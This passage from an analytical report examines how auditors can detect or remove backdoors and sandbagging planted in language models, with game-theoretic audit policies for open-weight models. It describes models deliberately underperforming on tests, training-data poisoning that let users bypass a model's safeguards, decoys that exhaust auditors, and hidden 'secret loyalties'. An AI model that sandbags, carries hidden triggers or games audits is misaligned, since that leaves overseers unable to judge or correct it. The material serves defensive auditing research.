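Tests for lying strike a worse balance between catching lies and avoiding false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and tried four lie detectors on them. Three of the detectors used the model's internal activity or its output probabilities, and had a balanced accuracy of 50 to 65 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The fourth detector, which read the model's written reasoning, reached 82 per cent, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

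If a detector catches 65 per cent of lies and clears 65 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers it flags are lies. Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier detector that had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in how its developers had set the alarm threshold, the detector caught 73.2 per cent.

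### Why a decoy has to be permissible

Under the reject rule, a decoy that breaks the auditor's rules defeats its purpose. Suppose the planter hides a backdoor in a coding model and adds a second, milder security flaw as a distraction. An auditor who confirms the milder flaw refuses the model, and the planter loses the backdoor too. A useful decoy therefore has to look suspicious enough to investigate but turn out to be permissible. Under the repair rule, a forbidden decoy harms the planter less. The auditor removes it, which uses up part of the removal budget.

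The auditor can make decoys riskier by rejecting any model with an oddity its developer can't explain. Each decoy then gives the auditor another reason to reject the model, much as a spare does.

This rule would hurt honest developers. Suppose 30 per cent of honest models have a noticeable oddity, and their developers can explain two thirds of these oddities. The auditor then refuses 10 per cent of honest models. If 100 out of 10,000 models contain a planted behaviour, the auditor refuses 990 honest models to keep out at most those 100. Unless the rule also deters planters, it is worthwhile only if a planted behaviour does at least about ten times as much harm as the loss of a good model.

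Developers often can't explain what their models do, because training has side effects. A small developer who has modified somebody else's open-weight model may not even know what data the original was trained on. The rule would also catch fewer planters than it seems to, since a planter can prepare an innocent explanation for a decoy.

A milder version would ask developers to list known oddities before the audit and count only unlisted ones against them. A planter could list the decoys too, but they would distract the auditor less if the auditor knew about them in advance. The auditor would still have to check that each listed oddity was as harmless as the developer claimed.

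### A contest with harmless distractions

The best test of decoys so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on tests of its ability. Developers or regulators might use such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a model that sandbags could end up without the safeguards it should have.

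One team prepared five models, of which three were harmless and two were sandbaggers. A sandbagger did at least 10 percentage points better on one or more tests when the input contained a password. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, computer hacking and noughts and crosses. The team could also give any model distracting habits that didn't affect its scores, and it gave them to two of the harmless models and one of the sandbaggers.

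The contest's decoys were harmless models. As under the reject rule, they could not score more than five points below the models they came from, and a referee checked that they showed no obvious signs of malice or sandbagging. Because the contest included these decoys, it could measure whether auditors wrongly accused clean models, which the blind audit by Marks and colleagues could not.

The auditing team didn't know which models were sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 hours of work in total to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both sandbaggers and at 50 per cent or less for every harmless model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

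| Model | What it was | Team's estimate, first phase | Team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking test, with distracting habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with distracting habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with distracting habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit for use. In the second phase, it got Cedar and Maple right but reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it scored two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have scored 2.5 on average.

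In the first phase, the team's alarms were less accurate than choosing models at random. Two of the five models were sandbaggers, so a random pick had a 40 per cent chance of being one. The team accused four models, of which one (25 per cent) was a sandbagger.

Most mistakes in the first phase came from reading answers and trying prompts. The distracting habits made harmless answers look suspicious, and some prompts improved harmless models as much as sandbaggers. Measurements of internal activity pointed clearly to Cedar, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. But the team gave these measurements little weight, because the distracting habits also set them off in other models and the team had trouble checking what they were detecting.

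Yew had no distracting habits. It was in effect the small, harmless model the team was using for comparison, presented as a larger one. The team expected a larger model to do better, so they mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones. False alarms can therefore come from an auditor's expectations as well as from decoys.

Before the main contest, the researchers held a 40-hour trial with five simpler models. The auditing team caught one of the two sandbaggers and somewhat suspected the other. It accused none of the harmless models, which had no distracting habits. This suggests that such habits caused many of the later false alarms, although the trial used different models.

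Lack of time also contributed. In the second phase, the team never got round to training any model on the hacking test, the only test on which Oak underperformed, or to training Yew at all. The researchers later found that training Oak on one correct example raised its hacking score by about 35 points, a result they believe would have convinced the team. Two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, suggest in a commentary that training might have been enough to win if the team had had more time and had not already been misled by other methods.

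The contest had only one auditing team and ten models, including those in the trial, so it can't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for the inspection game. Both of the main sandbaggers came from the same original model, and every test had clear right answers. The team's estimates may also be exaggerated, because the team could win only by being at least 90 per cent sure of each sandbagger.

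Some of the rules made the auditors' work harder than it would be in practice. The auditors could not compare the suspect models with one another or try to work out which original each had come from, though an auditor of an open-weight model would often do this first. Another rule helped the auditors by barring the opposing team from training its models against measurements of internal activity.

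A later method found a weak signal in the same two sandbaggers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With the add-on, 33.0 per cent of the sandbaggers' answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other planted behaviours. If one model in 100 were a sandbagger, a single such answer would raise the chance that a model is a sandbagger from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. Many answers together could be stronger evidence, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the same type for comparison.

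The answers also usually gave the wrong details. Oak often described its distracting habits alongside the sandbagging or instead of it. An auditor following up these answers would still have to separate the decoys from the real behaviour.

### Why removal was easier than detection

Training on a single correct example restored each sandbagger's full performance on the relevant test. It was less reliable for detecting sandbaggers, because it sometimes improved harmless models too. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science test, and the team took this as further evidence that it was sandbagging.

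Decoys don't interfere with removing sandbagging, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether an improvement is suspicious, as detection requires. The auditor only has to make sure that no model is still underperforming afterwards, and improving a harmless model does no damage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train models on the tests themselves in the short term, while researchers work on better detection.

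This method wouldn't work as well against a backdoor. The sandbaggers underperformed unless they received a password, so any ordinary test question brought out the bad behaviour and training could correct it. A backdoor's trigger may never appear in ordinary questions. Training on one task also barely improved Oak's performance on another. The researchers warn that models which sandbag to pursue a goal may resist training more than these did.

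For backdoors, the closest equivalent is blanket removal, which can damage clean models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a method that looks for a backdoor and repairs the model if it finds one. It raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most. Two other methods removed backdoors equally well but lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. Two more left clean models intact but were less effective at removing real backdoors.

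If the repair is mild enough, the auditor can tolerate many more false alarms than under the reject rule. But if a backdoor is removed without being detected, nobody has grounds to punish the planter. As with anonymous uploaders, removal then has to work almost every time to deter planting, unless backdoors are expensive to make.

### A cheap first look before the full audit

An auditor can plan for false alarms by first taking a quick look at many places and then fully examining a few. Suppose a full examination takes 1 unit of effort and always finds a behaviour that is there, while a quick look takes 0.1 units. The quick look gives a clue in 80 per cent of places with a harmful behaviour and in 5 per cent of places without one.

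An auditor who has a budget of 20 units and skips first looks can examine 20 of 100 places, which gives a 20 per cent chance of detecting a single behaviour. First looks at all 100 places use 10 units, and following up the five or so false clues uses about 5 more. This approach gives the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detection and uses about 15 units in total.

If decoys raise the share of false clues to 30 per cent, each first look uses an average of 0.4 units of the budget, including the full examinations it leads to. The budget then covers 50 places, and the chance of detection is 40 per cent, which is half the chance without decoys but still twice the chance without first looks.

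*The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, AAAI 2026) works out how to plan such an audit when targets differ in cost and value. The defender announces how likely it is to investigate each target and how likely it is to audit each one after seeing the clues. The attacker then chooses one target. The initial investigation can raise a false alarm or miss an attack.

The best plan is hard to compute because the audit may depend on the whole pattern of clues. Each target either shows a clue or doesn't, so n targets have 2^n possible patterns, or more than a million billion for 50 targets. The calculation also multiplies the chance of a first look by the chance of an audit after each result, which makes the problem non-convex. A computer improving a plan step by step can therefore get stuck on one that is better than all similar plans but not the best overall.

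Liu and Shen simplify the problem by letting the decision to audit a target depend only on that target's own clue. They prove that the defender can then always audit a target that shows a clue, and audit the others with some lower probability. To find these probabilities, they set a limit on the attacker's payoff and calculate the plan that enforces it using the least of the audit budget. They then lower the limit until the plan uses the whole budget. Each step is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

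In the best simplified plan, the defender does not need a first look at the target it expects the attacker to choose. First looks save money at the other targets because there is usually nothing to find there, so the defender can skip the full audit. They also discourage attacks on those targets, because an attack there would probably leave a clue.

Liu and Shen tested the method on randomly generated games. With 50 targets and an audit budget of 5, adding just 0.1 for first looks clearly improved the defender's results when the looks were accurate and used little budget. In another experiment, they calculated how large an audit budget a defender without first looks would need to do equally well. Adding 0.01 to 0.05 for first looks to an audit budget of 1 helped as much as adding a considerably larger amount for audits, even when a false clue was half as likely as a real one.

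In these simulations, the payoffs are invented and the attacker can't influence the rate of false clues. An attacker who plants decoys can raise that rate, so the auditor should test its first look on models that contain harmless oddities. A first look that works well only on ordinary clean models may produce far more false clues in a real audit.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

Most tests give a score, and the auditor decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more planted behaviours but also raises more false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors usually pick a conventional false-alarm rate, such as 1 or 5 per cent. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its detector's threshold so that about 5 per cent of clean prompts raise an alarm.

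A low false-alarm rate on each test can add up to a high rate for the whole audit. If an auditor examines 20 places, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a clean model has a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one. To keep the rate for the whole audit at 5 per cent, the auditor would need a rate of about 0.26 per cent in each place.

Avenhaus and Krieger argue that inspectors should choose the false alarm rate that best serves their purpose instead of following convention. In their model, a false alarm harms both sides, because the inspector has to resolve it and the inspected party suffers despite having obeyed the rules. A very low rate lets too many violations through, but a very high rate can also weaken deterrence, because a party that expects to be accused anyway has less reason to obey. In their examples, the inspected party obeys at any rate above a certain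 level under one set of payoffs, only at rates within a middle range under another, and at no rate under a third.

The same thing can happen with planted behaviours. Suppose an auditor tests half of all models and rejects those that raise an alarm. A supplier loses 3 if its model is rejected, whether or not the alarm is right, and gains 1 from an undetected backdoor. As in Avenhaus and Krieger's numerical example, the scores follow a bell curve, and the average is 1.5 standard deviations higher for models with a backdoor than for models without one.

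| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Supplier's average result from planting | Supplier's average result from not planting | Does the audit deter planting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.59 | −0.02 | No |
| 5% | 44% | 0.12 | −0.08 | No |
| 10% | 59% | −0.17 | −0.15 | Yes, just |
| 30% | 84% | −0.67 | −0.45 | Yes |
| 70% | 98% | −0.96 | −1.05 | No |

Neither conventional rate deters planting here. The best rate is about 10 per cent, the lowest that deters it, because higher rates harm honest suppliers for no benefit.

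The auditor also has to announce the rate and keep to it. Avenhaus and Krieger report that in related games, if the inspector instead chooses the rate at the same time as the other side chooses whether to obey, the equilibrium includes some violations. They consider the method mainly of theoretical interest for now, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

Decoys make the choice harder by bringing the scores of clean and tampered models closer together. If the difference between their average scores shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations to 1, no false-alarm rate deters planting in this example. The auditor could restore deterrence by testing every model instead of half, at a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent.

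## Audit policies for open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights helps both auditors and planters. A planter can test the model with the auditors' tools before uploading it, and may be able to stay anonymous. The right audit policy therefore depends on whether the supplier is an anonymous uploader or a company with a reputation to lose.

### What open weights change

| Feature of open weights | Effect on the detection probability, p | Effect on the planter's payoffs |
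|---|---|---|
| The planter can run public tests before release | Lowers it, by lowering the hit rate | None |
| Many parties can test the same file for years | Raises it, unless they all look in the same places | A late find leaves the planter with earlier gains |
| Nobody can recall released copies | None | Some of the gain survives detection |
| The planter may be anonymous or out of reach | None | Lowers the loss, L |

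Microsoft's scanner needs only the weights, so a planter can use it too. If a public test catches half of all backdoors, a planter who discards every version it catches will release only backdoors that the test misses. The auditor can then rely only on tests it has kept secret or tests invented after the release.

Auditors of open-weight models can benefit from later advances in testing. A company can quietly replace a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't change a file that others have downloaded. An auditor can therefore apply a test invented in 2028 to a file released in 2026, and the planter can no longer adapt the file to the test. Auditors and customers need to know that they have the same file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend checksums, which are short codes that are computed from the weights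 and change if the weights do.

Many auditors help most if they coordinate. Suppose ten auditors each examine 10 of 100 places with a hit rate of one half. If they choose their places independently at random, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding a single planted behaviour. If they divide the 100 places among themselves, the chance is 50 per cent. If they all use the same popular list of ten, a planter who has seen the list can avoid those places, and the chance is zero.

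Discovery also has to come soon enough to deter planting. If a planter gains 1 unit a year from a backdoor and loses 4 when it is discovered, planting is worthwhile whenever discovery takes more than four years on average.

In the basic game, the auditor finishes before anyone uses the model, whereas an open-weight model reaches auditors and customers on the same day. Some customers will keep using it after an auditor finds a backdoor, perhaps in a renamed copy. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that replacing such copies can take months. If a share k of the planter's gain survives detection, a planter who is caught gets kG − L instead of −L, and the deterrence threshold rises to

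p* = G/(L + (1 − k)G).

With G = 1, L = 4 and half of the gain surviving detection, the threshold rises from 20 to 22 per cent. With L = 0.25, the threshold is 133 per cent. Even certain detection wouldn't deter planting in that case, because the planter would lose 0.25 but keep 0.5.

The size of L depends on who the planter is. Banerjee and Aarne expect a state to risk diplomatic consequences and sanctions, an employee to risk prosecution, and a terrorist group to risk prosecution or military retaliation. These penalties all require somebody to identify the planter. Banerjee and Aarne don't consider criminals who want money a leading threat, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

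### A policy for a traceable company

Suppose a known company would gain 1 from an undetected backdoor and lose 4 in contracts and damages if an auditor found it. With a hit rate of one half, an audit of 40 random places out of 100 has a 20 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, the threshold at which the company breaks even. With 41 places, the company loses 0.025 on average by planting one.

The auditor can therefore announce that it will examine 41 places in every release, choose them at random once the weights are public, and follow the reject rule. Buyers can support the policy by writing the damages into their contracts, so that L doesn't depend on a court or on the company's reputation.

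The number of places the auditor must check depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the gain survives detection, the auditor must check 45 places. If instead the hit rate is 22.2 per cent, as for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, it must check 91. With both changes, auditing all 100 places only just reaches the threshold. An auditor with no recent evidence about its hit rate should plan for the larger numbers.

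Someone outside the company may also plant the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. A penalty on DeepSeek would not have deterred Pliny, but it would have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to check its data.

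Checking data is hard even for a willing company. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, a planter would need to insert about 287 million tokens of it, which is less than three millionths of the training text they assume for a very large model. The auditor should therefore examine the finished model as well, even when the company has good intentions.

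### A policy for an anonymous uploader

An anonymous uploader might lose only 0.25, perhaps by having an account with a good record closed. The threshold is then 80 per cent, which a single pass with a 50 per cent hit rate can't reach.

An auditor who examines a place three times finds a behaviour hidden there 87.5 per cent of the time, if the misses are independent. To reach a detection probability of 80.5 per cent, the auditor then has to examine 92 places three times each, which takes 276 looks. The more even schedule described earlier, with two looks everywhere and a third in some places, takes fewer.

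Independence is a strong assumption when the planter may have been able to run the tests. Suppose a backdoor has a one in four chance of being a kind that no available test finds, and each pass has a two in three chance of finding any other kind. A single pass still finds half of all backdoors on average, but three passes find only 72 per cent, and further passes cannot raise this above 75 per cent.

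Where 80 per cent is out of reach, the customer can reduce what the backdoor is worth. If blanket removal leaves the backdoor working with probability w, the planter's expected gain falls to wG, and the threshold becomes

p* = wG/(wG + L).

The auditor examines the file as uploaded, and customers run only treated copies. If w is 15 per cent, close to the worst result for Lethe against a prepared attacker, the threshold falls from 80 to 37.5 per cent, and one pass over 75 places reaches it. But 15 per cent is the chance that a single attempt works. A planter who can make 20 independent attempts has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the threshold back to 79 per cent. Every customer would also have to treat the model, because the planter can still profit from those who don't.

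Restricting what the model may do also reduces the planter's gain. Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control methods, which are meant to make an untrusted model safe to use, such as monitoring its actions, giving it narrow tasks and running it in an isolated environment. The planter's gain would have to fall from 1 to 0.25 for one pass over all 100 places to reach the threshold, and to about 0.06 for a pass over 40 places to reach it. The gain might be that low for an uploaded model that only sorts restaurant reviews, but probably not for one that writes software for a bank.

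Customers can also refuse anonymous uploads altogether. To compare these options, suppose that one upload in ten has a backdoor, which would do harm of 10, and that the upload is worth 0.5 more to the customer than the official model it came from, which is clean. The costs below are also invented:

| Policy | Expected harm | Cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the upload without checks | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
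| Examine every place once and reject after a find | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Use it after blanket removal (w = 15%) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Restrict its use, preventing 80% of the harm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Refuse it and use the official model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removal is the best policy here, but it is worse than refusal if more than 40 per cent of backdoors survive it. If the planter gets 20 attempts, removal is worse than using the model without checks, because the customer pays for a treatment that prevents almost nothing. Refusal becomes the best choice if the upload is worth only 0.1 more than the official model, which may be true of many altered copies.

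### Who should pay

An audit of an open-weight model benefits everyone who uses the model, so each user would like somebody else to pay. Suppose an audit costs 2 and saves each of ten users an expected 0.5. Together they save 5, but no user would pay for the audit alone. A shared fund solves this if enough of them join. Otherwise a government or the website that hosts the model could pay. A traceable company could pay a fee as a condition of sale, as long as it doesn't choose its own auditor, but an anonymous uploader can avoid the fee by using another website.

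Whoever pays auditors also has to reward them for doing the work well. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) models a government that funds private auditors but can't tell high-quality ones from low-quality ones. In this model, high-quality auditors detect unsafe conduct 60 per cent of the time, but quality costs them 1 unit more than they earn from it. Low-quality auditors detect nothing and break even. AI companies know which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to act safely.

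Suppose the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies learn to act safely when they face a high-quality auditor, who then catches nobody and loses 1. A low-quality auditor loses nothing, so auditors stop investing in quality and companies become unsafe again. In the earlier example, auditors with bounties had a different reason to tolerate planting, and they announced an audit rate just too low to deter it.

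Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if the auditor is later found to have missed something. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality auditor facing a company that behaves only under good auditing earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A low-quality auditor facing the same company must return the payment and earns nothing. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, this arrangement made companies safer, although some auditors still didn't invest in quality. Adding a bounty weakened the effect.

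The scheme can't get started if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, because a high-quality auditor in the model then keeps the payment only 36 per cent of the time and loses about 0.57 on average. The government also needs to learn about missed violations, which is difficult when a backdoor may stay dormant for years. If a missed backdoor is later discovered with probability q, a low-quality auditor keeps the payment with probability 1 − q. High-quality auditing is then worthwhile only if the payment exceeds 1/q. If q is one quarter, the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1.

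Open weights make it easier to check an auditor's work because later auditors can re-examine the same file. A government could hold part of each fee for several years and release it only if nobody has found a backdoor that the auditor should have caught. It could also mix models with known backdoors into the auditor's ordinary work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check for the filters that developers use on training data.

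Users might do some of the auditing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) models a developer who promises a certain level of privacy but is tempted to provide less to make its algorithm more accurate. Its users act as auditors, and some can get information more easily than others. The developer keeps closer to its promise when information is easy to get. Open weights give users access to the model but not the computing power or expertise to audit it, so ordinary users would need shared tools and published results to be much of a threat to a planter.

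### Developers who fix only what auditors check

An honest developer also adapts to an audit. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who receives statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor announces how accurate each statistic will be and how much follow-up it will get. The developer then divides its safety work to reduce its exposure to the audit with the least effort, which is not the same as reducing harm.

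Their worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1, and the auditor considers one of them three times as important as each of the others:

| | Equal attention to all three | Most attention to the important harm |
|---|---|---|
| Important harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each of the other harms remaining | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, unweighted | 2.51 | 2.59 |

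Concentrating on the important harm lowers the weighted total by 5 per cent but raises the unweighted total by 3 per cent, because the developer neglects the other two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how sure the auditor is about the weights. Burnat and Davidson show that the developer's response can make matters better or worse, and that auditing each harm in proportion to its initial size isn't always best. In their simulations, an auditor who anticipated the response did 13 to 20 per cent better, on their measure of poorly observed harm, than one who followed the importance weights alone. They have no evidence yet that real developers behave this way.

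The developer in this game neglects faults but doesn't plant any. The result still matters for hidden behaviours that an outsider plants through a company's training data, because the company will look hardest for them where it expects an audit. If auditors always test coding and never test medical advice, both the company and the auditors may miss a backdoor in medical advice. An auditor who cares mainly about coding should therefore give every other domain where a hidden behaviour could do serious damage some chance of being selected for testing.

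### What governments and institutes did in 2026

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three levels of tampering that make a model serve an attacker's purposes. The mildest is systematic political bias, which shows up whenever someone asks about a sensitive subject, so a tester can find it by asking repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find because it may stay dormant throughout an evaluation. The most serious is a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. They judged that models at the time weren't yet capable enough for this but might be soon.

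The levels need different audits. Queries on almost any topic are likely to reveal political bias, so a small sample is enough. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unlikely that queries alone would reveal a backdoor, so the auditor has to test many kinds of input and also examine the weights. A model with a secret loyalty could recognise an audit and behave well throughout, so repeated tests might all miss the loyalty for the same reason.

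They make four proposals to the US government:

- exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private firms try to poison advanced models
- voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats
- research programmes on detecting tampering, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted models

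The exercises could supply the hit rates that an audit policy needs, and the centre could stop auditors from duplicating one another's work. But the proposals concern the most advanced models, and Banerjee and Aarne deliberately don't extend the same requirements to cheaper or less capable ones, so the proposals would miss most anonymous uploads.

Government testing has so far concentrated on risks other than planted behaviours. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it had the access needed to search for backdoors. None of the benchmarks the report describes tests for triggers or planted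 behaviours.

CAISI's hijacking test measures how well the model resists a stranger's instructions. CAISI gave the model an office assistant's tasks and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. But a backdoor is something the model has already learned, so a model could pass every hijacking test and still have one.

CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Customers could have downloaded and adapted the model many times by then. CAISI also tested a compressed version, which seems to be the one Z.ai runs for its own users. People who download the full version have a different file, so auditors should state which version they examined.

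Congress has been more concerned with who made a model. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they made 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluating Chinese models systematically, and creating an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. A milder bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

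### Bias, weak security and planted behaviours

Censorship is easy to demonstrate by asking a model about forbidden subjects, but it doesn't show that anyone has planted a vulnerability. The public debate often treats evidence of censorship and evidence of planted vulnerabilities as if they supported the same conclusion. When the chairmen announced their investigation in April, they said that China's censorship regime trained the models and that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (quoted in Public TV English, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks*).

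| Finding | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The model follows a government's line on political subjects | Bias |
| The model helps to build tools for hacking | Weak safeguards |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in an email | Weak security against outsiders |
| The developer trained the model on a rival's outputs | Where some of its abilities came from |
| The model does something harmful only when a particular input appears | A hidden behaviour, possibly planted |

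GLM-5.2 has weak safeguards. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack. The House committees' foreword also describes break-ins at South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A backdoor audit would not have prevented these break-ins, because the attacker used the model's ordinary abilities.

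In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models for distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. If the accusation is true, an auditor might reasonably trust these companies less to respect contracts and expect contractual penalties to deter them less, but it is not evidence that their models contain backdoors.

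Even a trigger that works reliably does not show who is responsible. Ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident, and an outsider may have poisoned the data. Political training could also have side effects, such as making the model write worse code for a group it has learned to treat with suspicion. The cause hardly matters to a customer who follows the reject rule, because the behaviour is harmful regardless, but a government that wants to impose sanctions needs evidence of who planted it.

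### Excluding Chinese models or auditing by risk

The best argument for excluding Chinese models from sensitive work holds even if nobody has found a backdoor. A state can try every public test before release, so the hit rate against it may be very low. If the hit rate is 5 per cent, even a full audit deters only a planter who would lose more than 19 times as much if caught as it would gain if not, and a state might value access to a power grid far more than it fears sanctions. Waiting for proof also means removing the model after companies depend on it. The House committees cite Chinese DJI drones, which American police forces, farmers and power companies already used widely when the government restricted new models in December 2025.

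A government also cannot assume that buyers will run their own audits. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money upfront.

But excluding models by nationality leaves other routes of attack open. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with an imagined attack in which Chinese agents poison the training data of a coding model made by a leading American company. A ban on Chinese models would not prevent this, and it could make such an attack more attractive by closing off the option of attacking through Chinese models. It also wouldn't stop an anonymous uploader from tampering with an American open-weight model. And because anyone can rename a downloaded model, the ban works only if buyers can find out which models their products contain.

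The case for auditing by risk starts from the fact that a backdoor is worth much more to an attacker in some uses of a model than in others. The chairmen accepted part of this case in July. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted by Eastern Mirror, they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". They also acknowledged that Chinese models can offer lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Under a general ban, a company that uses such a model to summarise restaurant reviews would lose those savings and gain little security.

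Auditing by risk requires estimates of the gain, the loss and the hit rate, all of which may be wrong, but it does show where exclusion is needed. With a hit rate of one half, even a full audit can't deter planting in uses where the planter would gain more by succeeding than it would lose if caught. Excluding the model from those uses is safer than relying on an audit.

Excluding a model from sensitive work can also make audits more effective for its other uses, because every customer gets the same file. Suppose a backdoor would be worth 4 to its planter in sensitive infrastructure and 1 in all other uses, and the planter would lose 4 if it were discovered. The total gain is 5, so deterring the planter takes a detection probability of 5/9, or 56 per cent, which one pass with a hit rate of one half can't reach. If the government keeps the model out of infrastructure, the gain falls to 1 and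 the threshold to 20 per cent, so 41 places are enough to deter planting.

The result depends on enforcement. If a quarter of the sensitive use continues under other names, the gain is 2, the threshold is 33 per cent and the auditor needs 67 places. The bill of materials would therefore reduce the auditing that every other customer needs, as well as helping officials find banned models.
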